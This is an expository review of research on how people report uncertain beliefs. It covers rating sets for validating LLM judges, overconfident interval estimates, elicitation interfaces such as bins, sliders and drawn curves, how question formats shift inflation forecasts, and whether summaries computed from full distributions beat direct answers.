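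*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines the human ratings that researchers use to check language models that grade text. It compares asking raters for one option with asking for every option that could reasonably apply. If all raters think both "fear" and "surprise" fit but may choose only one, half might choose each. The distribution of answers would then suggest that the raters disagree, even though they all hold the same view.

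Asking for sets means raters no longer have to choose a single answer, but they may still overlook an option that applies or mark one that doesn't. The researchers therefore distinguish the set a rater marks from the set the same rater would consistently endorse when working carefully. Their model treats error rates as the same for all raters, which seems unlikely in a crowd where some people work much more carefully than others.

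### The smallest and largest possible value

For a quantity, the asker can request the lowest and highest possible values instead of a list. The judge in the earlier inflation example would answer 1% and 4%. Paying for a truthful answer has the same problem as before. If she now sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of an oil crisis that could push inflation to 10%, her highest possible value jumps from 4% to 10%, but her expected payment for any report barely changes. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) proves that no scoring rule can elicit a feature like this, whose value for a mixture of two beliefs is always the larger of its values for each belief.

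The word "possible" is ambiguous even when no money is involved. Hardly anyone would call 40% inflation strictly impossible, but a range that extends to 40% is of little use to a central bank. Judges therefore tend to leave out values they consider too far-fetched, and their thresholds may differ. Two judges with the same beliefs about inflation could report ranges of 1% to 4% and 0% to 10%.

In 1969, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students at Harvard for ranges of values, using a different wording for each of four groups. One group gave values that they thought the truth had only a 1% chance of falling below and a 1% chance of exceeding, and the truth fell outside their ranges 46% of the time. When the chance was 0.1% at each end, the truth fell outside 40% of the time. The figure was 47% for students who gave the minimum and maximum possible values, and 38% for those who gave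 "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values. Nothing should fall outside a true minimum and maximum, yet those ranges failed about as often as the ones that allowed a 2% chance of error. Alpert and Raiffa ended up imploring their students to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", as Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) recall in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*.

An asker can avoid the word "possible" by naming a probability, such as "give a range that you are 80% sure contains the answer". The judge can choose the ends so that she thinks the truth has a 10% chance of falling below the range and a 10% chance of falling above it. A payment rule can elicit each end. For the lower end, the asker charges her 9 cents for every unit her report is too high and 1 cent for every unit it is too low. Raising the report slightly costs her 9 cents per unit if the truth is below it and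 saves her 1 cent per unit if the truth is above it. The expected cost and saving balance when she thinks the truth has a 10% chance of being below her report.

### Stated ranges are too narrow

Specifying how likely a range should be to contain the truth makes the question clearer, but people's ranges still contain it too rarely. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2004), Soll and Klayman asked people for low and high estimates of facts such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight, with a stated chance that the answer lay between them. The ranges contained the answer much less often than that. People were much less overconfident when choosing between two possible answers.

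Part of this could come from random variation in the width of the ranges. Suppose a judge's errors follow a bell curve and her 80% ranges are the right width on average, but half are 50% too narrow and half are 50% too wide. The narrow ones contain the truth 48% of the time and the wide ones 94% of the time. She looks overconfident because the average is only 71%, since widening a range by 50% raises its hit rate less than narrowing it by 50% lowers it.

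However, Soll and Klayman found that the main cause was that ranges were consistently too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as needed. Under the same bell curve, an 80% range of that width would contain the truth only 39% of the time. The shortfall varied between subjects and between men and women, and depended heavily on how people were asked for the range.

Winman and colleagues suggest that people recall a small sample of similar cases and treat it as if it represented all of them, which would make their ranges too narrow even if they did not overrate their own knowledge. Suppose a judge remembers four comparable values and gives the lowest and highest as her range. On average, a new value from the same source has only a 60% chance of falling inside. But if someone else proposes a range and asks how likely it is to contain the true value, the share of remembered cases inside it is a fair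 estimate. The model therefore predicts severe overconfidence when people produce ranges and almost none when they judge ranges given to them. Both experiments in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) found this pattern.

### Does the range reflect the belief?

A low hit rate shows that a judge's ranges were too narrow for what she knew. It doesn't show whether she believed they were likely to be right or had doubts that the ranges didn't reflect. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people gave 90% ranges for quantities such as the population of Spain. They then estimated that ranges like these would be right far less than 90% of the time, in some cases about 50%.

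*The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay that Mandelkern co-wrote, cites a similar result. When people estimated how many of their own 90% ranges were right, the average answer was 6 out of 10. The essay concludes that people misunderstand the question and give ranges in which they have roughly 60% confidence. On this view, much of the error comes from how people report their beliefs rather than from the beliefs themselves. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* reports that Budescu and Du found 90% ranges too narrow, 70% ranges about right and 50% ranges too wide, which also suggests that people don't adjust their ranges enough to the percentage requested.

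Misunderstanding cannot explain all of this overconfidence, because people are also overconfident when nobody asks them for a range. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* asked for single estimates and varied the cost of guessing too high or too low. As with the 9-cent and 1-cent charges, someone who is unsure should shift her estimate towards the cheaper mistake, and shift it further the less she knows. People shifted less than their actual knowledge warranted. This suggests that many people really are overconfident and that asking for a range makes them appear more so.

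In their 2023 experiments, Soll and colleagues found that people knew they lacked knowledge but didn't know how to allow for it when spreading probability over the possible values. If that is right, urging judges to admit their ignorance won't be enough, and the asker needs to change the question.

### Better ways to ask for a range

The best-known change is a four-step question from Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. The usual three-point question fixes a confidence level and asks for a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess. The four-step version asks for realistic limits and a best guess without naming a level, then asks how confident the expert is that the range contains the truth. The last step relies on the finding that people are better at judging a range than at producing one to match a set confidence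 level.

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four-step version in three studies with 21, 24 and 34 experts, who predicted rates of infectious disease or populations of marine invertebrates. The experts' 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time. That is much better than in earlier studies, but those used other people and other questions. In the two studies that compared the formats directly, the four-step version did better by 0.61 standard deviations. With so few experts, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the benefit could be large or almost nothing.

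Later methods did not ask judges to state a range. With *More-Or-Less Elicitation*, judges make a series of choices in a computer program, which constructs the range of values that their choices have not ruled out. This is close to Coombs's idea of crossing out wrong answers. In four experiments comparing More-Or-Less Elicitation with eight direct methods, it greatly reduced overconfidence and produced more accurate best guesses. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010), Haran, Moore and Morewedge divided all possible outcomes into intervals and asked for the probability of each. People who did this first considered a wider span of values when they later gave ordinary 90% ranges.

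The asker could let judges answer as usual and stretch their ranges afterwards, but the right multiplier depends on the judge, the subject and the wording. Ranges that are 40% as wide as they should be need to be multiplied by 2.5. In two experiments by Murphy and Winkler, however, weather forecasters gave 75% ranges for the next day's high temperature, and the truth fell outside them 27% and 21% of the time, close to the intended 25%. Stretching those ranges would have made them worse. In *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), Jon Baron likewise says that the research he knows points to a psychological problem, which no mathematical method will fix consistently.

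An asker with several judges can also combine their ranges. Park and Budescu reanalysed data from earlier studies, including Soll and Klayman's, and found that combined ranges were less overconfident than individual ones. Suppose three judges expect inflation of 1% to 2.5%, 2% to 3%, and 2.5% to 4%. Averaging the ends gives a range of about 1.8% to 3.2%. This is no wider than the judges' ranges are on average, but its centre is likely to be closer to the truth because some of their errors cancel out. Taking the lowest and highest ends gives 1% to 4%, which also allows for their disagreement. A combined range may be a better forecast of inflation, but it does not report what any one judge believes.

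## How do people report a full distribution, and how far does the question shape the answer?

A range doesn't show how a judge spreads probability inside it. The judge who expects inflation of 1% to 4% puts 55% of her probability between 2% and 3%, but she could give the same range if she thought every rate in it equally likely. To report her full distribution, she must give numbers for several parts of the range or make a picture of the distribution, and either method can add its own errors.

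### Filling the bins one at a time

Experimental economists have long asked people to type a probability for each bin, mainly because the form is easy to program. The inflation judge types 15, 55 and 30 into three boxes and leaves the rest at zero. The numbers must add up to 100, so she can't correct one without changing another. A form with 30 bins can also take a lot of typing.

Sliders replace the boxes with bars that she drags up or down. The software can rescale the bars to total 100%, which saves her the arithmetic but makes the percentage each bar represents depend on the others. If three bars are equally high, each stands for 33%. Doubling the height of one raises it to 50% and lowers the other two to 25%, although she hasn't touched them.

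A third method gives the judge a fixed number of tokens to place in columns. With 20 tokens, each worth 5%, the inflation judge puts 3 in the column for 1% to 2%, 11 in the next and 6 in the last. Her total can't go over 100% because she runs out of tokens. But she can't report a 1% chance. That would take 100 tokens, which could mean 100 clicks. *A JavaScript library for adding distribution builders to your experiments*, from Decision Science News, credits the idea to Kabus, who used poker chips in 1976. The best-known digital version, Distribution Builder, dates from 2000.

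*Different methods elicit different belief distributions* (Hu and Simmons, 2024) compared tokens with sliders in ten studies with 14,553 participants. Tokens gave more accurate distributions, but the results were mixed when the true distribution had most of its probability at low values and a long tail of high ones. This seems to be because slider users tend to start with the lowest bins and put too much probability in them, which does little harm when those bins do hold most of the probability.

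To test this, Hu and Simmons reversed the order of the sliders for some participants. They measured error as the largest gap between the true and reported chances of falling at or below any point on the scale. In the usual order, participants did worse with sliders than with tokens when the long tail was at the low end (an error of 0.22 against 0.19) and equally well when it was at the high end. With the order reversed, they did worse with sliders when the tail was at the high end (0.23 against 0.20) and about equally well when it was at the low end. The disadvantage of sliders therefore comes from where people begin, and it is small compared with the error of about 0.20 that remained even with tokens. In another of the studies, participants who had already used tokens did no worse with sliders, which suggests that they had learned a better way to do the task.

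### Drawing the shape

A judge who knows roughly what her distribution looks like could sketch it instead of filling in bins. *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions* (Crosetto and De Haan, 2023) introduced a tool for this called Click-and-Drag. The judge clicks to create points and drags them into position, and the software joins them with straight lines. The resulting curve sets the height of every bin, so thirty bins take no more work than seven. But the probabilities between points come from the straight lines and may not reflect anything the judge thinks.

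The forecasting website Metaculus gives the judge a preset curve to adjust with three handles. The middle handle moves a bell curve along the scale, and the outer two widen it or stretch it to one side. This is quick if her belief is roughly bell-shaped. But a single curve has only one peak, so it fits badly if she expects either very low or very high inflation but nothing in between. A judge in a hurry may also leave the curve at its starting position.

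Crosetto and De Haan compared four interfaces: the drawn curve, sliders, typed numbers and their own imitation of the Metaculus curve. They recruited 372 participants on Mechanical Turk and gave each of them one interface and 24 bar charts to copy. The charts had 7, 15 or 30 bins and came in four shapes: a symmetric hump, a lopsided hump, a shape with two peaks, and an erratic version of the two-peaked shape. Participants had either 45 or 15 seconds for each, and a perfect copy earned 20 cents. The researchers scored accuracy as follows:

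accuracy = 100% − (sum of the gaps between target and copy across all bins)

Suppose the target is the inflation judge's belief and a participant enters 20%, 50% and 30% instead of 15%, 55% and 30%. The gaps of 5, 5 and 0 points add up to 10, so the accuracy is 90%. Misplaced probability counts twice, because it is missing from one bin and surplus in another. An accuracy of 61%, the average for the drawn curve, therefore means about a fifth of the probability was in the wrong place.

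| Interface | Overall | 7 bins | 15 bins | 30 bins | 45 seconds | 15 seconds | Charts barely attempted, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn curve | 61% | 69% | 62% | 52% | 66% | 55% | 1.0 |
| Sliders | 49% | 70% | 52% | 26% | 60% | 39% | 1.5 |
| Preset curve | 47% | 48% | 46% | 48% | 49% | 46% | 11.4 |
| Typed numbers | 43% | 64% | 43% | 20% | 52% | 33% | 4.1 |

The drawn curve scored best overall because it did much better with many bins. Typing 30 numbers in 15 seconds leaves half a second for each, so the low scores for typing partly reflect how fast people type. With 7 bins and 45 seconds, sliders were more accurate on average than the drawn curve for all four shapes, by 2 points for each of the two single humps and by 14 to 16 points for the other two shapes. There is therefore little reason to prefer drawing when there are only a few bins and the judges are willing to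 take their time.

Some of the differences also come from participants who gave up. Among those who skipped no more than three charts, typed numbers overtook sliders in accuracy, 53% to 51%, and were the most accurate method with 7 bins, at 74%. But this group included only 47 of the 91 people who typed, compared with 90 of the 95 who drew, so the remaining typists were probably unusually diligent. Everyone saw the charts in the same order, with all the 45-second ones first, so the drop in accuracy at 15 seconds includes any effect of practice or fatigue.

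The preset curve beat the drawn curve on only one of the 24 charts, the erratic shape with 30 bins and 15 seconds, by 36% to 23%. Crosetto and De Haan attribute this to the preset curve starting as a wide bell that already overlapped with the target, while the other interfaces started with every bin at zero. Participants who had 45 seconds for the same shape reached only 39% with the preset curve, so the extra time helped little. Only two of the 95 people who used the preset curve made a real attempt at 21 or more of the charts. They averaged 67%, so the tool may work well for someone willing to master it, but two people are too few to tell.

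These results measure how well people can copy a distribution they are shown. A judge asked about inflation has no chart to copy, and an interface that is good for copying could still lead her to report something she doesn't believe. The task may also favour drawing, because the target was itself a drawing. Crosetto and De Haan acknowledge that people may not think of uncertainty as a picture, and that sliders and typing would better suit a belief concentrated in two separate bins.

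They also asked participants for their own beliefs about the highest temperature in New York City on 4 July 2022, two weeks later. The scale had 31 bins, nearly all of them two degrees Fahrenheit wide. With sliders, 8.5% of participants put all their probability in a single bin, as did 6.7% of those who typed. Nobody did so with either of the curves. It is more likely that these participants wanted to get the question over with than that so many were certain of the temperature to within two degrees two weeks ahead. The smooth humps from the drawn curve look more sensible, but they are also the easiest shape to draw. The drawn curve did earn the best average score under the quadratic rule, 0.53 against 0.46 for typing, but those scores are based on only one day's weather.

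### Fixed values or fixed probabilities

An asker can also skip the picture and ask for a few points on the distribution. One way is to fix the values and ask for probabilities. Asked for the chance of inflation below 2% and above 3%, the inflation judge answers 15% and 30%. Bins use this method with more values. The other way is to fix the probabilities and ask for values. Asked for the rates that inflation has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below, the same judge should answer about 2.2%, 2.6% and 3.2%. With either method, the asker has to assume some family of curves to fill in the rest of the distribution.

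Fixed probabilities require the judge to understand what a quartile is, and people who don't may put the upper quartile below the median. Research on ranges also suggests that people who must produce values place them too close together. Fixed values avoid both problems, but they show the judge which numbers the asker thinks are worth asking about and can require her to judge very small probabilities.

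In *Eliciting beliefs as distributions in online surveys*, Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmueller (2021) tested both methods with about 3,600 people on Mechanical Turk. Each participant watched the results of 100 imaginary local elections, at half a second per result, and then described what they expected using one of five formats. The researchers had drawn the results from a known distribution, so they could check the answers. Unlike the chart-copying task, this one required participants to form a belief from what they saw, although few people learn about real elections this way. The main analysis covers the roughly 60% of participants who passed two attention checks.

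For each condition, the researchers fitted one curve to everyone's answers and calculated its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the two are identical. The table shows the sum of the divergences for four versions of the elections, whose distributions were symmetric or lopsided, with a small or large spread. The last column comes from a separate survey.

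| Format | What the participant gives | Total divergence | Standard deviation of forecasts of Donald Trump's 2020 vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manski question | most likely, lowest and highest values, then probabilities for the lowest and highest | 0.28 | 5.4 points |
| Fixed probabilities | median and both quartiles, with a chance to correct them | 0.65 | 7.5 points |
| Tokens | 100 balls placed in bins | 0.91 | 13.1 points |
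| Fixed values, far apart | most likely value, then the chances of a result below 40% and above 60% | 1.31 | 17.9 points |
| Fixed values, close together | the same with 45% and 55% | 1.48 | 16.3 points |

The Manski question, named after the economist Charles Manski, performed best. The participant chooses the two outer values and then assigns probabilities to them, so neither is fixed in advance. The median participant took 170 seconds, compared with about 200 for fixed probabilities or tokens and 149 to 157 for fixed values, but these differences were not statistically significant.

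Fixed probabilities did better than fixed values overall, but their advantage came from the symmetric elections. When the results were lopsided with a large spread, fixed probabilities had a higher divergence (0.47) than the two versions with fixed values (0.41 and 0.46). Leemann and colleagues suggest that participants with a symmetric belief can check their answers by placing the quartiles at equal distances from the median, which doesn't work for a lopsided belief. Participants in the fixed-probability format also saw the four intervals they had created and could change them if they didn't seem equally likely. Without this review step, the divergence for the lopsided, widely spread elections was 0.98. A large part of the success of fixed probabilities may therefore be due to the review step, which the fixed-value questions lacked.

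With fixed probabilities, the fitted curve for the symmetric elections with a large spread was too narrow, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points instead of 6.4, while fixed values generally gave curves that were too wide. Rounding of small probabilities could explain the excess width. In the symmetric elections with a small spread, the true chance of a result below 40% was only about 1.4%. If a participant rounds this up to 10%, a bell curve fitted to the answer has a standard deviation of 7.8 points instead of the correct 4.5. Rounding down can't compensate, because an answer can't be more than 1.4 points too low. The curve fitted to participants' actual answers about 40% and 60% had a standard deviation of over 10 points.

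This comparison helps formats that collect only a few numbers, because the researchers fitted curves from the same family that had generated the elections. If the true distribution had had two peaks, only the tokens could have shown them. Each fitted curve also describes an average belief, so a format could do well even if individual participants gave poor answers, as long as their errors cancelled out.

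The last column of the table shows how much the question format can matter in a real forecast. Before the 2020 presidential election, Leemann and colleagues asked 500 people what share of the popular vote Trump would get, again assigning each person a format at random. The average forecast varied between formats, and the spread varied far more. A bell curve centred on 48% with a standard deviation of 17.9 points gives Trump a 16% chance of winning less than 30% of the vote. With a standard deviation of 7.5 points, the figure for fixed probabilities, that chance is below 1%. The researchers called the wide forecasts useless because past elections had been much closer. Nobody knows what the participants believed, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the beliefs of five groups of about 100 people differed this much, so most of the gap must come from the questions.

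*Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions* also favours asking for values, though for partly different reasons. In a laboratory experiment, participants either gave probabilities for preset intervals or made several point predictions at once, from which the researchers worked out a distribution. Pay for the point predictions depended on how close they were. Point predictions were faster and more convenient than probabilities, and better predicted what participants did next. They also produced less overconfidence, whereas fixed probabilities were the only format that produced overconfidence in the election experiment, possibly because participants making point predictions never had to think about quartiles. However, the centres of the distributions from point predictions were more biased, and participants who knew little about the quantity were less accurate without intervals to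 guide them.

### How bins suggest an answer

Those intervals may help uninformed judges, because someone with no idea of the inflation rate can see from the form which rates the asker takes seriously. But the intervals also bias the answers of everyone who sees the form, even if the asker didn't intend them as a hint.

Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023) measured this bias in *Measuring Inflation Expectations* by changing a question from the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations. The original question has ten bins centred on zero, from deflation of 12% or more to inflation of 12% or more. In December 2021, they gave about 1,300 Americans either this scale or one of twelve variants, with about 100 people per scale. Moving all the limits down by four percentage points lowered the average forecast from 5.6% to 4.3%, and moving them up by four points raised it to 6.6%. The average was −0.3%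 when the limits moved down by 12 points and 8.2% when they moved up by 12.

The result for the 12-point downward shift should be interpreted with care because the top bin on that scale was "0% or more". The researchers treated open-ended bins as twice as wide as their neighbours, so this one ran from 0% to 8%, with a midpoint of 4%. A respondent who was certain of 7% inflation could only choose that bin and would count as expecting about 4%. But this underestimate can't explain an average below zero. Respondents must have given deflation a substantial chance at a time when prices were rising by about 7% a year.

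People seemed less sure of their forecasts when the scale was wider. When the researchers doubled the width of every bin, the average standard deviation of a respondent's forecast rose from 3.1 to 6.1 points, almost exactly as it would if people ignored the labels and filled in the same positions on the page. People did pay some attention to the labels, since making the bins four times their original width raised the figure to 8.9 points, rather than the 12.3 expected if they had ignored them.

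Bins could have this effect in at least two ways. A respondent may assume that the middle of the scale represents a normal outcome and answer relative to that. People also tend to give an event more probability when a question splits it into several parts. Suppose the inflation judge thinks deflation is impossible but feels she ought to put something in every bin, so she spreads 20% of her probability evenly across the ten bins of the New York scale. Five of those bins are for deflation, so she reports a 10% chance of it.

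*On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations* (Boctor, Coibion and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of the same thing from a survey that put two questions to the same American households in November 2020. One question used the ten New York bins. The other asked respondents to name a low, a medium and a high inflation rate and divide 100 points among them. Respondents also gave a single prediction.

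With the bins, 29% of respondents gave some probability to all ten bins, including deflation of more than 12%, which last happened in the United States in 1921. The average chance respondents gave to deflation was as high as 33.5% with bins, compared with 1.3% with scenarios. Both questions mentioned deflation, so the word alone doesn't explain the difference. After an adjustment for outliers, expected inflation averaged 2.5% with bins, 4.1% with scenarios and 3.6% in the single predictions. The standard deviation of a respondent's distribution averaged 4.0 percentage points with bins and 1.4 with scenarios.

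Each person answered both questions, so differences between groups of people can't explain these gaps. Fewer than 5% of respondents gave two ranges with the same endpoints, even after the researchers rounded the scenarios to the nearest bin limits. On average, a person's two ranges overlapped by only 35% of their average width. The overlap was 58% for unemployment, where the bins covered a wider range relative to what people expected and there was no equivalent of deflation to confuse them.

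Boctor and colleagues lean towards scenarios, partly because scenarios agreed better than bins with respondents' single predictions. When a respondent's single prediction was one point higher, the mean from their scenarios was 0.61 points higher on average, but the mean from their bins was only 0.11 points higher. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both scenarios and single predictions let people type almost any number. Someone who exaggerates inflation will do so in both, so the two will agree even though both are wrong. A tenth of respondents gave scenarios with an average of 34% or more, when actual inflation was 1.2%. Bins prevent such extreme answers, even from people who really expect 30% inflation.

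The narrower spread doesn't show that scenarios capture people's doubt more accurately, either. About 26% of respondents effectively gave only one inflation rate, either by repeating it or by assigning it all 100 points. Some may have been certain, but others may have misunderstood the question or wanted to finish it quickly. Bins probably overstate doubt when respondents feel obliged to fill every box, and scenarios probably understate it when respondents don't bother to name three different rates.

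A survey that runs for years must also decide whether to move its scale when inflation changes. If the New York scale had moved up by four points in December 2021, the average forecast would have risen by about a point with no change in what people believed. If the scale stays fixed while inflation rises, more answers fall in the top bin, which doesn't distinguish 13% from 30%. Becker and colleagues warn in the version they published in 2026 that such scales can also produce false changes in reported uncertainty. An asker could avoid preset bins by letting judges choose their own dividing points, for example by having them repeatedly name the value that splits a range into two equally likely parts.

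## Is a summary computed from a full distribution better than one stated directly?

In several experiments, people described a whole distribution more accurately than they stated its mean or range. Many askers need only such a summary. An economist, for example, may want just the mean of each person's inflation forecast, or a range that the person is 90% sure of. Calculating these figures from a full distribution may make them more accurate, but the judge has to fill in every bin, and the asker then discards most of the detail.

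The judge doesn't have to calculate the mean, or even know what a mean is. If we place each probability at the midpoint of its bin, the inflation judge's 15%, 55% and 30% give a mean of 0.15 × 1.5 + 0.55 × 2.5 + 0.30 × 3.5 = 2.65%.

### One hundred numbers in a minute

In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) told 619 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine a huge bag of ping-pong balls, each with a number from 1 to 10. They then flashed the numbers of 100 balls on the screen, one every 0.6 seconds. Each participant saw one of six sets. In the most lopsided set, 41 balls were numbered 1 and only one ball had a number above 6. Another set was its mirror image, and the rest included a symmetric hump and an even spread. Participants then predicted another 100 balls from the same bag, and the right answers were the figures for the balls they had just seen.

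One group placed 100 virtual balls in ten columns by clicking buttons. Each of the other participants answered one kind of direct question:

- the numbers on the 1st, 11th, 26th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 100th balls, if all 100 stood in a row from smallest to largest
- the mean, with an explanation of how to calculate it
- the "average", with no explanation
- a number that they were 90% certain the next ball would equal or exceed, and another that they were 90% certain it would not exceed, which together make an 80% range

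| Measure | Stated directly | Computed from the columns |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the seven balls | 2.09 | 0.94 |
| Answers exactly right | 26% | 49% |
| Answers wrong by 3 or more | 33% | 11% |
| Average error for the mean | 1.58 | about 0.9 |
| Share of balls inside an 80% range | 48% to 65%, depending on the question | 82% |

The stated means were only slightly more accurate than a fixed guess. People who had watched all 100 balls had an average error of 1.58, or 1.36 if the question used the word "average". Always answering 5.5, the middle of the scale, would have given an average error of 1.81 across the six sets.

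Even after averaging over participants, the answers for the seven balls were wrong by 1.47 with direct questions and 0.78 with columns, so the direct answers were biased as well as noisy. When the right answer was one unit higher, the stated answer was only about half a unit higher, while the computed one was 0.91 units higher.

Goldstein and Rothschild also showed each set in two random orders, which should make no difference to a prediction. The average answer changed by 1.2 units between orders with direct questions and by 0.4 with columns. They took this as a sign that direct questions are more open to irrelevant influences, but only about ten people answered for each combination of set, order and format. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 2.5, the averages of two groups of ten will typically differ by about 0.9 through chance alone. Much of the apparent effect of order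 may therefore be noise.

*Eliciting Expectations* (2024), from the University of Chicago's business school, reports a similar advantage for full distributions when the quantity is a percentage change, such as the return on an investment. Participants received information about a known distribution, then either stated their beliefs directly or built a full distribution. Directly stated means were noisy and much too high, and stated ranges gave unreliable estimates of volatility (how widely returns vary). Full distributions gave more accurate estimates of both.

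Both methods, however, accurately captured differences between distributions. If someone adds four points to every mean, they will report 12% and 9% for two investments that really return 8% and 5%, but the three-point gap will be right. A direct question may be good enough if the goal is only to compare two investments. It would not have been good enough for the positions in the ball experiment, where direct answers shrank differences by about half.

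### Why direct answers go wrong

People may not know what a mean or a percentile is. Goldstein and Rothschild tried to rule this out by explaining the mean and by asking about balls in a row instead of percentiles. About 60% of the people who answered the seven questions still gave numbers that went down at some point, which is impossible when the balls run from smallest to largest. Excluding these people removed about four-fifths of the gap. The error of the direct answers was then only 26% larger than that of the columns (about 1.2 against 0.94), and the group averages were equally accurate in both formats. The remaining 40% were probably unusually careful, and the researchers did not screen the column group in the same way. Even so, much of the columns' advantage seems to come from a question that many people misread or didn't take seriously.

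The errors in people's stated means probably didn't come from giving the most common number instead, as many people do when a question asks only for a best guess. In the five sets that had a most common number, it was only about 0.7 away from the mean on average, so people who gave it would have been about twice as accurate as those who actually stated a mean.

Small slips also affect the mean less when participants place balls in columns. A participant who types 8 instead of 5 for the mean is wrong by 3, but one who puts a single ball in column 8 instead of column 5 changes the computed mean by only 0.03. If the slips are independent, those to the left and right partly cancel out. But if the participant puts every ball one column too far to the right, the mean rises by a full unit.

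Direct answers had 1.7 times the error of the columns for the mean and four times the error for the 100th ball. This suggests that cancellation isn't the main reason for the columns' advantage. Cancellation should help the mean most and the extremes least, because the position of the highest ball can depend on a single click.

Part of the advantage comes from the form itself. Ten columns always put the seven balls in the right order, however little thought goes into them. Someone who paid no attention and put ten balls in every column would have been wrong by 1.76 on average for the seven balls, less than the 2.09 of people who answered directly. The participants who filled in columns did contribute something of their own, since their error was 0.94, only about half that of an even spread. Goldstein and Rothschild considered whether columns might correct people's errors much as a spelling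 checker does, but doubted it because columns did better on all ten of their measures. Most of those measures come from the same sets of columns, though, so they are not ten separate pieces of evidence.

Goldstein and Rothschild think it more plausible that people remember the balls fairly accurately and make errors when they have to put an answer into words or numbers. They also wanted to test whether columns make people recall more of what they saw. Numbers near the middle may come to mind first, and someone who has to place 100 balls must keep searching until they remember the rarer ones. This would explain why the computed ranges were wide enough. To separate memory from the ability to summarise, the researchers proposed having people fill in the columns and then state the mean of what they have drawn. If people get that mean wrong, they have trouble with means rather than with remembering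 the balls.

A question can also ask for the summary directly and show respondents the distribution it implies. In *Direct elicitation of parametric belief distributions*, respondents used two sliders to set the mean and variance of their inflation forecast. Compared with the bins of the New York Fed's survey, the sliders produced higher means and much smaller standard deviations. The slider distributions were also more strongly correlated with respondents' single predictions, and respondents found the sliders easier. So people may be able to state a mean and a spread when they can see the distribution. Nobody knew the respondents' true beliefs, though, so the sliders may not have been more accurate.

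### Ranges computed from bins

*A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* tested whether computing ranges from a full distribution could avoid the usual narrowness of ranges people state directly. Participants gave a probability for each bin, and a program turned these into a 90% range. It started with the most probable bin and added neighbouring bins while the total stayed at or below 90%, then took the fraction it needed of the next bin. For the inflation judge, the bins from 2% to 4% hold 85% of the probability. The program would get the missing 5% by adding a third of the bin below, which holds 15%, giving a range of about 1.7% to 4%.

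| Quantity | Participants | Stated 90% ranges that held the truth | Computed 90% ranges that held the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature in Pittsburgh a month later | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| High temperature in Washington a month later | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years when 20th-century US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The computed ranges did better because they were wider. For the presidents, they averaged 36 years wide, compared with 18 for the stated ranges. The midpoints of the computed ranges were no closer to the truth in any of the experiments.

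The bins in the temperature experiments may have revealed part of the answer. In the Washington experiment, some participants saw a scale spanning 100 degrees Fahrenheit and others saw one spanning 200, but both scales were centred at about 35°F, and the actual temperatures were between 31°F and 40°F. A participant who knew nothing and favoured the middle of the scale would have done well. The questions about presidents are a fairer test, because everyone had to answer within the 20th century and the right years were spread across it. The computed ranges still did better than the stated ones there, though they fell well short of 90%.

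The width of a computed range also depends on how the form divides the scale into bins. In the Washington experiment, participants gave some probability to 4.2 bins on average when the scale had ten main bins, and to 6.4 when it had twenty. They did not use twice as many bins when the bins were half as wide, so the computed ranges were narrower. Becker and colleagues found the same kind of dependence in inflation forecasts.

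Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, found that computed ranges were wider than stated ones in most of the studies where they could compare the two methods. They suspected that this was partly because people feel obliged to put something in every bin, as may have happened with deflation in the inflation surveys. To learn whether people were really less confident, they needed a measure that did not depend on the format.

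Their participants predicted sports scores or the preferences of other people in the survey. A randomly chosen group also filled in a distribution. Everyone then rated their confidence and gave the chance that their prediction was close to the truth. In one study, they could also bet a 20-cent bonus on it. Across ten studies, filling in a distribution usually made people slightly more confident and never clearly less so, although it should have lowered their confidence if it made them more aware of their doubt. In two studies on basketball scores, people who had filled in a distribution put the chance that their prediction was within five points about five percentage points higher than people who had only made a prediction. Participants were overconfident to begin with, and their predictions did not improve enough to justify the increase.

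Hu and Simmons attribute this to how people fill in the bins. Most participants put over half of their probability in the three bins closest to their prediction, which may have persuaded them that they were right. They could still put a little probability in distant bins, so a judge can be confident and still give a distribution with a wide 90% range. In the basketball studies, marking which bins were possible, without giving them probabilities, did not raise confidence. When participants first marked the possible bins and then filled in a distribution, over 60% gave some probability to bins they had left unmarked. This fits the suspicion that people feel obliged to fill the bins, but they might also leave a bin unmarked because they think a 1% chance isn't worth mentioning.

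In a study of American football scores, the width of a range was only weakly correlated with people's willingness to bet (−0.05 for stated ranges and −0.11 for computed ones). Confidence ratings and stated chances were better guides, with a correlation of 0.28. Asking judges directly may therefore be a better way to learn how confident they feel, even if a computed range contains the truth more often.

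Using bins may also be useful as training, if the benefit carries over to ranges people state later. Participants who first filled in bins for eight presidents later stated ranges that averaged 20.8 years wide, compared with 15.6 years for those who stated ranges first. Hu and Simmons could not reproduce this effect in what they describe as a cleaner test.

### When nobody has seen the distribution

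A judge in the ball experiment can fill in the columns by remembering how often each number appeared. A forecaster has seen no such sample of next year's inflation rates, and may not have a distribution in mind until someone asks for one. Andre, Chopra and colleagues point out in *Do People Have Economic Expectations?* (2026) that people are often inattentive to the economy and that the expectations they report are fragile and depend on context. A full distribution might therefore be a precise record of beliefs the judge made up while filling in the form.

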